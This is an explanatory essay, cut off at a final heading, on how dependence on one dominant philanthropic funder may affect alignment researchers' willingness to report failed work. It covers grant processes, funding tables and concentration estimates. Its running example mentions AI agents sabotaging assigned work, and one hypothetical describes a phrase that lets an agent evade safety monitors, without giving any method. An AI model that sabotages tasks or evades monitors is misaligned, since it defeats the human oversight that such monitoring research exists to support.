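# Dependence on one dominant funder and how openly alignment researchers report failed work

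## Who pays for alignment research and who hears how it went

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that deals with making AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes both building and deploying such systems in the subject, and its aims include preventing harmful side effects and keeping the systems under human supervision and control. Teams inside companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do this work, as do nonprofit laboratories such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, university academics, and independent researchers who live on small grants. The companies pay their own teams. Most of the others rely heavily on philanthropy, and the largest share of that money comes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

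An alignment researcher who will need money from the same dominant funder again in two years may hesitate to publish failed work. Funders reply that they expect failures and accept them. Readers who see only the successes will overestimate how well the methods work.

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 do non-technical work. Such counts depend on who is included. Arb Research, which Coefficient Giving pays to review technical AI safety each year, guessed that the teams who adjust models' behavior after the main training run alone have more than 500 people.

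### The funders

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna, so Coefficient Giving's staff find grantees and recommend grants. Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015. It announced its new name on November 18, 2025, and turned its program areas into funds that other donors can pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Tuna told Stanford PACS that donors besides her and Moskovitz supplied over $200 million in 2025. That is roughly a fifth of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes that year, so Tuna and Moskovitz were still its main donors.

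Manifund, a platform where people post funding proposals in public, keeps a running tally of the field's funders. The edition of November 1, 2026 of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has these amounts:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Funder and adviser, mainly with Tuna's and Moskovitz's money |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
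| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Adviser to wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Pool of more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn's money, with Moskovitz's from 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Joint funding round, new in 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
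| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Training organization that now makes small grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | German investor Jan Beckers's fund |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Public proposal platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70 percent of the 2025 column and a little over half of the forecast for 2026. Both shares are estimates, because they are based on figures that Manifund calls best guesses from public information. Some of the money also appears twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund.

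The forecasts can also be far off. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but ended at $63 million, and Moskovitz supplies $29 million of that. The forecast for the OpenAI Foundation rests largely on the foundation's June statement that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients.

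A bigger limitation here is that the columns cover AI safety as a whole, including policy work, training courses, journalism, and research on AI's effect on young people. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving combines two of its funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for global catastrophic risks more generally ($85.0 million). The funder's own count comes somewhat closer to a figure for alignment research, though it doesn't separate alignment from other work either. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of this grantmaking put commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million of it committed in August alone.

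Funders outside the table matter too, especially for academics. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million program with company and philanthropic partners, which has announced its first 60 awards. A well-known nonprofit can also raise money from several funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the laboratory's principal supporters for 2025.

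Funding for individual researchers has been less stable. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. It made only 20 in 2025, and its parent organization, EA Funds, closed it in August 2026. BlueDot Impact has taken over part of this work, including a career-transition program that Coefficient Giving handed to it in September. Manifund also records that on October 3, 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund took the unusual step of publicly withdrawing a grant recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it found objectionable. By the fund's account, the withdrawal had nothing to do with failed research, but it showed other grantees that a funder may reverse a decision over what a recipient says in public.

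### One grant, from first call to renewal

Suppose a four-person nonprofit wants two years of funding to test whether a monitoring program can catch an AI agent quietly sabotaging its assigned work. Usually, a Coefficient Giving grant investigator, the staff member who handles the grant, contacts the nonprofit rather than waiting for an application. After a first conversation, the investigator writes a short note for senior colleagues and, if they agree, spends one to three months on the case. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* estimates that the grantee spends around 20 hours on the process. The two sides discuss the planned work, the difficulties the nonprofit foresees, and what it would do with more or less money.

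The investigator then writes up the case in detail and sends it to the people who approve grants. They often decide within two weeks and typically need nothing more from the grantee. A separate legal entity, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, makes its checks and pays the grant. More than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants are paid. The process has since become faster. Coefficient Giving reported in September 2026 that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and that it had approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

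The nonprofit has written very little up to this point, which is the funder's policy. Karnofsky (2015) explained the policy in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, when he was leading what became Open Philanthropy. He observed that many funders make grantees write long documents about their plans, strengths and weaknesses, often with goals to measure them against later. His team preferred to write the case for each grant itself, using conversations, informal messages and existing documents, because this gave it control over the quality of the write-ups and spared grantees a burden. He also thought it logical for the funder to do the writing, since the purpose of a write-up was to assess the grant by the funder's own values and strategy.

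Once the money has arrived, our imagined nonprofit has up to four occasions to tell the funder how things are going:

1. **Check-ins.** The investigator asks for an update, commonly every six months, in a phone call or through a form. The questions concern progress, difficulties, and whatever the approvers left open. Small grants may have no check-in at all, and some grants have more frequent ones or a formal reporting process.
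2. **Requests for a change.** A grantee that wants to alter its budget or make significant changes to its activities must take this to its program officer, under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. It must also ask if it needs more time. If it finishes a project-only grant with money left over, it has to return the remainder or obtain an extension.
3. **Compliance reports.** By default the funder requires no formal written report. The law does require short narrative or financial reports for certain grants, typically those to individuals, to companies, to foreign organizations without American tax-exempt status, and for lobbying.
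4. **Renewal.** As the end date approaches, and if the grant is of a renewable kind, the funder investigates again. This time it concentrates on what has happened since the last grant and on the case for another.

The compliance report, where a grantee might naturally describe failed work, is close to a formality. Where the Silicon Valley Community Foundation asks for one, Coefficient Giving tells grantees that it does not use the report in renewal decisions and typically never sees it, and encourages them to spend as little time on it as possible. An independent researcher with a personal grant may therefore write a report each year that nobody with a say over the next grant will read. The funder learns about failed work mostly through conversations with people who may soon ask for a renewal.

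*The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* describes grant renewals in detail, though Coefficient Giving's AI teams may handle them differently. A renewal application consists of a budget, a list of the current grant's top accomplishments with evidence of progress toward its goals, and a list of new goals. The investigator then meets with the grantee and asks follow-up questions. The application has no separate section for failures, although a grantee that missed a goal would presumably have to explain this in the meeting. When the program declines to renew a renewable grant, it often funds one more year at the same level so that the grantee can adjust.

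A lot of money can depend on these conversations. Coefficient Giving reported renewing its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four.

### What outsiders can see

Almost none of this reaches the public. In 2015 Open Philanthropy stated in its standard grant agreement that it intended to write publicly about the grant. A year later Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, announced that the organization had stopped writing in detail about every grant. The cases had become harder to explain to a general reader. For example, two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken him more than 70 hours. Some of the subjects were controversial, and the staff had begun to keep their internal write-ups separate from the public ones, so publishing meant extra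 work. The funder learned most from conversations with close contacts, but he noted that program officers tended not to publish notes of these conversations, which were sometimes sensitive.

Until mid-2025, Coefficient Giving published a brief public page on most grants. Under its current practice, described in *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, an outsider can expect a database entry within a few months of the award. The funder withholds a few entries to protect grantees' safety, privacy or effectiveness, and sometimes waits for the grantee to make its own announcement. Manifund could not find the $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organization under Geoffrey Irving, or the grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research in the database, although Coefficient Giving had announced both elsewhere. Publication delays may explain such gaps.

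The old grant pages summarized the work a grant was meant to support, so readers could learn what the funder hoped for but seldom how the work turned out. The absence of a second grant doesn't reveal much about the outcome either, because the first may have been non-renewable, the grantee may have found money elsewhere, or the entry for the second may be late.

Smaller funders vary in how much they publish about their grants. EA Funds used to issue payout reports in which fund managers explained each grant, but it found them time-consuming and replaced them with a database that lists each grant's recipient, amount and project summary. The Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no itemized list of its grants, and Manifund can itemize only about 9 percent of the fund's estimated giving. Manifund's own platform is the exception because proposals there are public from the start, but it moved only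 about $6 million in 2025. So the public usually learns that a project failed only if the people who ran it publish an account.

### Three kinds of failure

"Failure" can mean a null result, an abandoned research agenda or a closed organization. These are worth distinguishing because outsiders are much more likely to notice some than others.

A null result is a finding that the expected effect or improvement did not appear. In the example above, the nonprofit might find that its monitor catches no more sabotage than a simple keyword filter. The team may have done everything well, and the finding is useful because other groups can then skip the experiment or try it differently. But outsiders cannot trace a null result that is never published, and the funder will hear of it only if the grantee mentions it or the investigator asks. Karnofsky did describe a preference for grantees doing original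 research to share their data and write a pre-analysis plan, which states what they will test and how before they see the results. A public plan would at least let readers notice that a promised test was never reported.

An abandoned research agenda is a line of work that its proponents give up because they no longer expect it to reach its goal. People in the field can disagree with that judgment. One null result rarely ends an agenda, and an agenda can end after a run of successful papers if the researchers conclude that the results will not lead to a safe system. Researchers also drop good ideas for better ones, or change jobs. All of this looks the same from outside, because the papers simply stop. Arb Research tries to track work that did not pan out, but its reviewers rely on public material, say that they are not specialists in most of the areas, and spend about two hours on each entry.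 The funder is better placed to know why work stopped, because a grantee with project money has to explain a significant change of direction, and any grantee that seeks renewal has to say what it now intends to do.

An organization's closure is the easiest outcome to notice. Staff leave, the website stops being updated, and in the United States a nonprofit's annual tax filings eventually stop. The funder will also know, because any unspent project money has to be returned. The cause is harder to learn. An organization may close because its research failed, but also because a founder leaves, a larger group absorbs it, or the money runs out while the research is going well. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its outgoing managers gave a reason, which Manifund summarizes as partly institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-adjacent work. Without such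 a statement, an outsider cannot tell whether a closed alignment laboratory's research failed.

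## What dependence on one funder means

Whether people admit that a project failed will depend partly on what they could lose by saying so. Dependence has to be judged for each grantee, because a funder that pays for most of a field may matter little to a laboratory that earns its income from testing contracts, while a small foundation can matter a great deal to a researcher whose whole salary it pays. Three quantities describe most of a grantee's dependence on a funder: the share of the grantee's budget that the funder provides, the chance of replacing that money if it stops, and how far other funders share or copy that funder's judgment.

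A single year's accounts can misrepresent how much of a laboratory's income comes from one funder. Redwood Research had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the tax filings cited in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter article. Its 2024 expenses were $2.9 million, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The filing doesn't name donors, though the article puts Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood over the years at about $25 million. Large grants arrive irregularly and often cover several years of work, so the drop in revenue doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had lost confidence in Redwood. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. An average over a full grant cycle gives a better idea of one funder's share.

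Whether a grantee can replace a lost funder depends on how long its savings last as well as on other funders' interest. A grantee with a year of savings can approach several funders in turn, but one with two months of savings may have to close before the first of them decides. A second funder's grant can also lead the first funder to give less. Someone involved in one AI safety project, who asked to remain anonymous, reported that the project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy when it received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then reportedly offered to cover the smaller of the project's two budgets, minus the $200,000. An Open Philanthropy employee who responded could not identify the case. If the account is right, the second grant made the project less dependent on Open Philanthropy without adding to its total budget.

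The third quantity matters because a grantee that loses one funder usually turns to others in the same field. If those funders ask the same advisers or trust the first funder's verdict, the grantee may lose all of them at once.

### How concentrated the money is

No public source lists every alignment grantee's budget by funder, so the best available figures describe the field as a whole. A standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squares of all the shares. It is 1 if a single funder pays for everything and 0.25 if four funders pay equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. The amounts in Manifund's table of funders give these results:

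| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Total of all listed amounts | $566.2M | $1,852M |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 409 / 566.2 = 72% | 1,000 / 1,852 = 54% |
| Square of that share | 0.522 | 0.292 |
| Sum of the squares of the other shares | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.541 | 0.330 |
| Equivalent number of equal funders | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Amounts are available for eight funders in 2025 and thirteen in 2026, but the money was about as concentrated as if it had come from two equal funders in 2025 and three in 2026. The drop in concentration depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation. If the foundation gives only the $130 million it was finalizing in June, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 rises to 58 percent.

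*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a lower estimate, putting Coefficient Giving at 30 to 40 percent of all tracked AI safety funding, based on $336 million since 2017. But it also gives $336 million as the funder's total for all causes since 2011, which can't be right because the funder directed more than $1 billion in 2025 alone. Manifund's figures deserve more weight, although they are rough.

Losing one grant is a different problem from losing the funder. In 2025, a laboratory that Coefficient Giving had turned down for $1.6 million would have needed about 1 percent of the $157 million that the other listed funders gave. If Coefficient Giving had left the field that year, its grantees would have needed $409 million from the same funders. The 2026 comparison is much better, at $1 billion against $852 million, but most of the $852 million already has other uses.

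### What an admission of failure might cost

Suppose a nonprofit with a $2 million budget is considering whether to publish an account of a failed project, and that publishing would lower the chance that each funder renews its grant by 10 percentage points. The expected loss from each funder is the size of its grant, times 0.10, times the chance that the nonprofit cannot replace the money. The sum of these losses is the expected cost of publishing.

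| Who funds the nonprofit | Money at risk | Chance of not replacing it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder with 80% of the budget; the rest is income that the admission doesn't affect | $1.6M | 75% | $1.6M × 0.10 × 0.75 = $120,000 |
| Four equal funders who judge independently | 4 × $500,000 | 25% | $2M × 0.10 × 0.25 = $50,000 |
| Four equal funders who think alike | 4 × $500,000 | 100% | $2M × 0.10 × 1 = $200,000 |

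Admitting failed work costs the nonprofit less than half as much with four independent funders as with one dominant funder. With four like-minded funders, it costs more than with the dominant one, partly because the whole budget is at risk and partly because nobody is left to ask for a replacement grant. In this example, four funders are better than one dominant funder only if the nonprofit has more than a 40 percent chance of replacing a lost grant. So having more funders helps only to the extent that their judgments differ.

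The average loss also doesn't show how likely the nonprofit is to lose everything. If the four funders decide independently, there is a 34 percent chance that the admission costs the nonprofit at least one grant, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that it costs all four. If they always make the same decision, there is a 10 percent chance of losing all four. An organization can usually survive losing a quarter of its budget by cutting staff, but losing everything means closing, so its managers may reasonably fear funders who decide alike more than the expected loss alone would justify.

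The most uncertain number is the 10-point drop in the chance of renewal after an admission of failure. If the dominant funder's chance of renewing falls by only 2 points, the expected loss in the first row drops to $24,000, which is less than the loss with four independent funders whose chances each fall by 10 points. A funder that values honesty enough could even become more likely to renew. Concentration makes a single funder's attitude to failure matter more, whether that attitude is harsh or generous.

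### How far the funders think alike

Coefficient Giving influences grants beyond those its own main donors fund. According to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its partnerships team advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety, and offers them portfolios of recommended grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by its staff, forecasts about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, and more from dozens of other funders. A grantee funded by two donors whom Coefficient Giving advises may therefore owe both grants to one investigator's opinion.

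Personal ties may also bring funders' opinions closer together. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a field in which funders and researchers often come from the effective altruism movement, live in the same few cities, and hire from one another. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, says it is misguided that interest has surged in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. He attributes the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. That is one critic's opinion, and the article doesn't test whether different funders make similar grant decisions. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so at least some grantees publish criticism of the network that supports them.

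There are also signs that funders act independently. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to recognize that more capable AI models had made technical safety work more valuable, and says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making independent grants in this area. The donors it advises don't always follow its recommendations. Oliver Habryka, a critic who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, understood one of its senior grantmakers to say that outside donors reject most of the grants the grantmaker's team refers to them. Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has priorities of his own, including legal limits on AI development and off-switches. A grantee can exploit these differences over what is worth funding. It is harder to find out whether the funders also react differently to an admission of failure, because none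 of them publishes its reasons for declining a renewal.

### When funding has stopped

The largest shock came from outside research, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its founders' philanthropic grants ended. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss at roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants, but gives no source for the figure. Moskovitz later recalled that he had seen FTX as progress toward a field with several large funders, though never as sufficient, and that he became preoccupied with the lack of them again after the collapse.

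Some grantees found replacement funding. One researcher who lost an FTX grant for his salary obtained a smaller grant elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy agreed to pay the difference between that and the amount it had approved for him. But such a shock sends many grantees to the remaining funders at once, so each is less likely to find a replacement. The shock also raises the remaining funders' shares of total funding, even if none of them gives an additional dollar.

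Good Ventures caused a smaller shock in 2024, when it decided to stop funding several areas that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. These included work on wild animals, on farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and on whether AI systems could have moral standing (which funders call digital minds). It wanted to concentrate on a smaller set of strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. The announcement did not describe the dropped research as a failure. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophic risks.

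Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that worked in several of these areas, had mixed success in replacing the money. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, committed to supporting Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026. When Rethink Priorities described its situation some months later, its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding, and its work on digital minds had some money but no long-term commitments. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was once again willing to support work on digital minds.

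Both shocks hit grantees regardless of how well their research had gone. This somewhat weakens the case for keeping quiet about failure, because a grantee that hides bad results can still lose its funding for unrelated reasons. But a grantee that has just lost a funder may guard its relationship with the next one more carefully.

### The dispute over Good Ventures' influence

Habryka makes the most direct complaint about how one donor's preferences affect the field. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he mainly claims that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He argues that a project had to be both good and obviously free of reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.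 The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided. Habryka also has a personal stake, since Open Philanthropy had cut funding for some of Lightcone's programs, including work on a new grant platform that he hoped would attract more donors.

Moskovitz objected to the claim that concern with public relations motivated him. He said his energy, attention and political influence were "more finite than capital." He also agreed with Habryka that the field needed more funders, and said he regretted it if Open Philanthropy had discouraged attempts to find them.

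In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and posts as lukeprog, tried to correct what he regarded as misconceptions about its AI grants (lukeprog, 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*). He wrote that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had limited money, staff and knowledge and, like most funders, turned down the vast majority of opportunities. In the discussion that followed, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He added that his team regularly recommended such projects to other donors and that good proposals were scarcer than money.

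The two men also disagreed about how much those other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team, but didn't give a full breakdown. Their argument was about 2024, so other donors' share of about a fifth in 2025 doesn't settle it. Habryka also wanted to count only grants that wouldn't have happened without Open Philanthropy.

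The dispute shows that a grantee may have to satisfy first the staff who investigate a grant and then the donor who pays for it. A program officer with technical training can tell a careful experiment with a null result from a badly run project, but a donor with little time may notice only that the project failed, or may decline for a reason unrelated to research quality. The episode is weak evidence about candor, because neither Habryka's claim nor the replies concern a grantee that lost funding for admitting a failure.

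Coefficient Giving has since argued publicly for reducing its own dominance. Its 2025 call for more funders gives four reasons, none of which concerns what grantees feel able to report. Some strong opportunities fall outside what Good Ventures wants to support. Policy groups benefit from donors who fit their politics or region, such as European funders for a European group. Other funders could correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots. The field also needs more money overall. Coefficient Giving estimates that the opportunities it can recommend to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, though it has an obvious interest in making its advice attractive to them.

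The same call describes a practice that could make grantees' funding sources less independent than they look. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, so a dollar from elsewhere can let them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. This gives grantees a good reason to find other donors. But if a grantee keeps strictly to its limit, losing $100,000 from a second donor can oblige it to give up about $100,000 from Good Ventures, so a bad report that worries only the second donor could cost it about $200,000 in total.

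### The comparison with malaria research

Malaria research had a similar argument in 2008, after the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation had become a dominant funder. The New York Times obtained a memo about the issue that Arata Kochi, head of the malaria program at the World Health Organization (WHO), had written to his director general. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008), Kochi feared that the foundation's dominance would lower the quality of peer review and could end WHO's role in making policy.

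Kochi's argument about peer review is the part most relevant to alignment. He described the leading malaria scientists as "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked to that of others in the group. According to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*, this gave the scientists an interest in protecting one another's work, which made an independent opinion hard to find. So a dominant funder could affect both whether researchers admit their own failures and whether they point out other people's. In a field of about 600 full-time technical researchers, many of the people qualified to review an alignment paper are likely to share a funder with the team that wrote it.

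Kochi also worried that the foundation was steering everyone toward the same treatment. BioSpectrum (2008), quoting The Economist, reports that he asked what would happen if researchers put all their effort into combination therapies based on the drug artemisinin. Signs of drug resistance had already appeared. If the favored approach failed, few groups would have been working on an alternative.

The foundation rejected the criticism. Tadataka Yamada, who ran its global health program, said it encouraged a lot of external review, and a WHO spokeswoman described the memo as the view of one department. Kochi also had an interest in the dispute, since WHO's own authority was at stake. Amir Attaran, a health-policy expert at the University of Ottawa, agreed with him and said the foundation's malaria chief intimidated scientists, but the reports don't measure how scientists behaved.

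The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) reports that the foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year. It compares this with an annual average of $84 million in the 1990s, presumably for the whole field. Fierce Biotech indicates that part of the $1.2 billion also paid for fighting the disease directly, so research funding probably grew less than the comparison suggests. Even so, the foundation paid for a great deal of work that might otherwise not have happened, as Coefficient Giving has in AI safety.

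*Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention* later applied Kochi's warning to cervical cancer research that the Gates Foundation supported, and accused the supported studies of a persistent bias against Pap tests. The paper argues for Pap tests, so it is not a neutral source, but its charge is easier to test than Kochi's because readers can compare the methods of funded and unfunded studies on the same question. This comparison is difficult in alignment research, where few such pairs exist.

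### The case for a single large funder

Few people can judge alignment research, and many of them would rather do the research themselves. Manifund's tally lists about 70 staff for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking, 13 at Longview Philanthropy, and one or two at several smaller funders. Even so, Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main thing that keeps it from doing more. Splitting its money among four organizations would also split its staff, leaving each with fewer people who could recognize a good experiment with a disappointing result. A funder with less expertise might rely more on visible success, and so could tolerate failure less, even if no grantee depended on it heavily.

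A large funder can also take risks that smaller ones can't. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks have come in 2026, and it encourages grantees to budget more for computing power and salaries. Its $160 million grant to start Resolution was larger than the $157 million that all the other listed funders together gave in 2025. Speed is a weaker argument for concentration. Coefficient Giving has become fast, but the Tactical Opportunities Fund was set up to move quickly and has a small fraction of Coefficient Giving's budget.

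A single funder saves grantees time too. Applying to four funders with processes as demanding as Coefficient Giving's would take about 80 hours instead of 20, and the grantee would then have four sets of check-ins. Familiarity reduces the work further. Alex Altair, an independent alignment researcher who recently selected members for a new team, told Transformer that applicants he already knew were much easier to deal with, since he had to vet strangers from the beginning. But this convenience benefits people inside the network. A newcomer has to persuade the same funder without the personal trust that might soften the effect of a failed first project.

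Finally, a dominant funder has a stronger reason than a minor one to find out about failures. When two laboratories unknowingly repeat the same unsuccessful experiment, a donor that pays for 5 percent of the field bears little of the cost, but one that pays for more than half has often funded both. A dominant funder can also compare results from many grantees and warn one team about a problem that another has already met. These benefits depend on grantees telling the funder what went wrong, and they do not reach researchers at companies and universities who never speak to its staff.

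## What counts as a candid report, and what silence tells a reader

A candid report tells readers, unprompted and in time to be useful, about the failures that would change their judgment of the work. A laboratory falls short of this if it tells only its funder that a project failed, or if it publishes an account that contains no false sentence but leaves readers believing the project succeeded. Whether relying on one funder makes grantees less candid therefore depends partly on what candor requires.

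A researcher who answers every question frankly but volunteers nothing is not candid, because outsiders rarely know which questions to ask. An accurate account also falls short if it appears after other teams have spent a year on the same unsuccessful method, because it comes too late to help them. A list of minor troubles, such as a late hire or a slow computing cluster, isn't candid if it omits that the method didn't work.

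### Honesty, transparency and criticism of the funder

Honesty, in the narrow sense of saying nothing false, requires much less. Grossman (1981) uses this sense in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a study of what sellers tell buyers. He counts a seller as truthful for saying nothing, or for saying that a one-ounce diamond weighs at least half an ounce. In this sense, the nonprofit laboratory whose monitoring program catches no more sabotage by AI agents than a simple keyword filter would be honest if it published nothing, or if it reported that the monitor catches many attempts at sabotage. Readers would not learn about the failure in either case.

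Transparency means releasing documents. The same laboratory could put its code, experiment logs and grant application online without mentioning the comparison with the keyword filter. A patient reader might work out from the logs that the monitor had failed, which an honest summary alone would not let them do, but few readers will spend days on this. A laboratory can also be candid without being transparent. If the logs contain a company's confidential data, it can keep them private and still state plainly that the monitor failed.

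Criticizing a funder is different from reporting one's own failures. A researcher who publicly attacks a dominant funder's priorities takes a risk, but may never have mentioned a failed project of their own. Transformer's criticism of the network that supports it is therefore evidence of some independence, but not that grantees admit their own failures. Criticism and candor overlap when the funder helped cause the failure, for example by urging a team to hire too quickly. A candid account must then include the criticism, so the team risks annoying its funder both by admitting the failure and by assigning the funder part of the blame.

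### Candor in private and in public

A laboratory might tell its grant investigator at a six-month check-in that its monitor failed. But if it publishes nothing, a doctoral student elsewhere may spend a year building the same monitor. The laboratory's staff may feel that they have been completely open, since they hid nothing from their funder.

A public report of failed work does not always inform the funder's decisions. An independent researcher with a small grant and no check-ins may post a frank account of a failed project that nobody at the funder reads. A laboratory may publish its postmortem a month after the funder renews its grant, which is soon enough for other researchers but too late for the renewal decision.

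Knowing whom a grantee has told about a failure helps explain its silence elsewhere. A public postmortem will probably reach the funder eventually, so a grantee that wants to hide a failure from its funder must also hide it from the public. Once it has told the funder, it has less to lose with that funder by publishing. If it still publishes nothing, the likelier explanations are lack of time, embarrassment in front of colleagues, or worry about other donors. Fear of the dominant funder could still explain the silence if the funder minds publicity more than failure, as Habryka's claims about Moskovitz's concern for his reputation would suggest.

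### How a report falls short without a false statement

Suppose the laboratory tested its monitor on 12 kinds of sabotage and found an improvement over the keyword filter on only one. Without writing anything untrue, it could keep readers from learning this in several ways:

- It never writes the work up. The staff move on to the next project, and the results stay in a shared folder.
- It reports only the outcome that succeeded. Its paper describes the one kind of sabotage on which the monitor did better and omits the other 11.
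- It presents an abandoned goal as a change of direction. Its website announces that the team now builds test datasets for other people's monitors, without explaining that its own monitor didn't work.
- It is vague. It describes the results as "mixed" or "promising in some settings", which readers can interpret as they like.
- It delays. It publishes all 12 results, but two years later, when others have already built similar monitors.

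Selective reporting can mislead even when the reported result is accurate. If the monitor is really no better than the filter, and each test has a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance of at least one apparent success in 12 independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. A reader who knows only about the successful test would give it a lot of weight, but would give it little if they knew about all 12.

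Evasion is hard to prove from vague wording, because an overcautious team may use the same words. Readers can test a sentence by asking whether it would also describe a better result. For example, "promising in some settings" could describe a monitor that worked on one kind of sabotage or on ten.

### Hard cases

Suppose the laboratory discovers that a short, innocent-looking phrase lets an AI agent evade its monitor, and that the phrase also defeats monitors that companies already use. It publishes nothing because the result would help anyone who wants to evade monitoring. The laboratory could still be candid by announcing that the monitor is unreliable, withholding the phrase, and giving the details privately to its funder and the affected companies. If even the announcement would be dangerous, the laboratory may be right to stay silent, since researchers have other duties too, but it is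 not being candid with the public. A laboratory with an embarrassing result can offer the same excuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart. A funder who has heard the details can judge whether the excuse is genuine.

Suppose a team's monitor didn't work, but the team sincerely describes the project as a major step forward because it thinks it now understands why the monitor failed. If the team also states that the monitor did no better than a keyword filter, the report is candid, because a skeptic has the facts needed to disagree. If the team leaves this out because it no longer thinks of the result as a failure, the report isn't candid and can mislead readers, even though the team is honest. What the team wrote before the experiment, in a grant application or a pre-analysis plan, is a better guide to whether it reached its goal than its later opinion.

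Some failures may be temporary. If the monitor fails in March and the team thinks a software bug is responsible, few people would object to the team spending a few months looking for the bug before saying anything. If the team is still looking after two years and has reported nothing, other teams have probably lost time that a short note could have saved them. The team can report that the first version failed while it is still working on a second.

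Members of a team may also disagree about an approach. For example, two researchers might leave because they think it is hopeless, while the director wants to continue. The director can be candid without accepting their verdict, but readers deciding whether to build on the approach would want to know why two of the people who knew it best gave up on it.

### Why silence should be bad news

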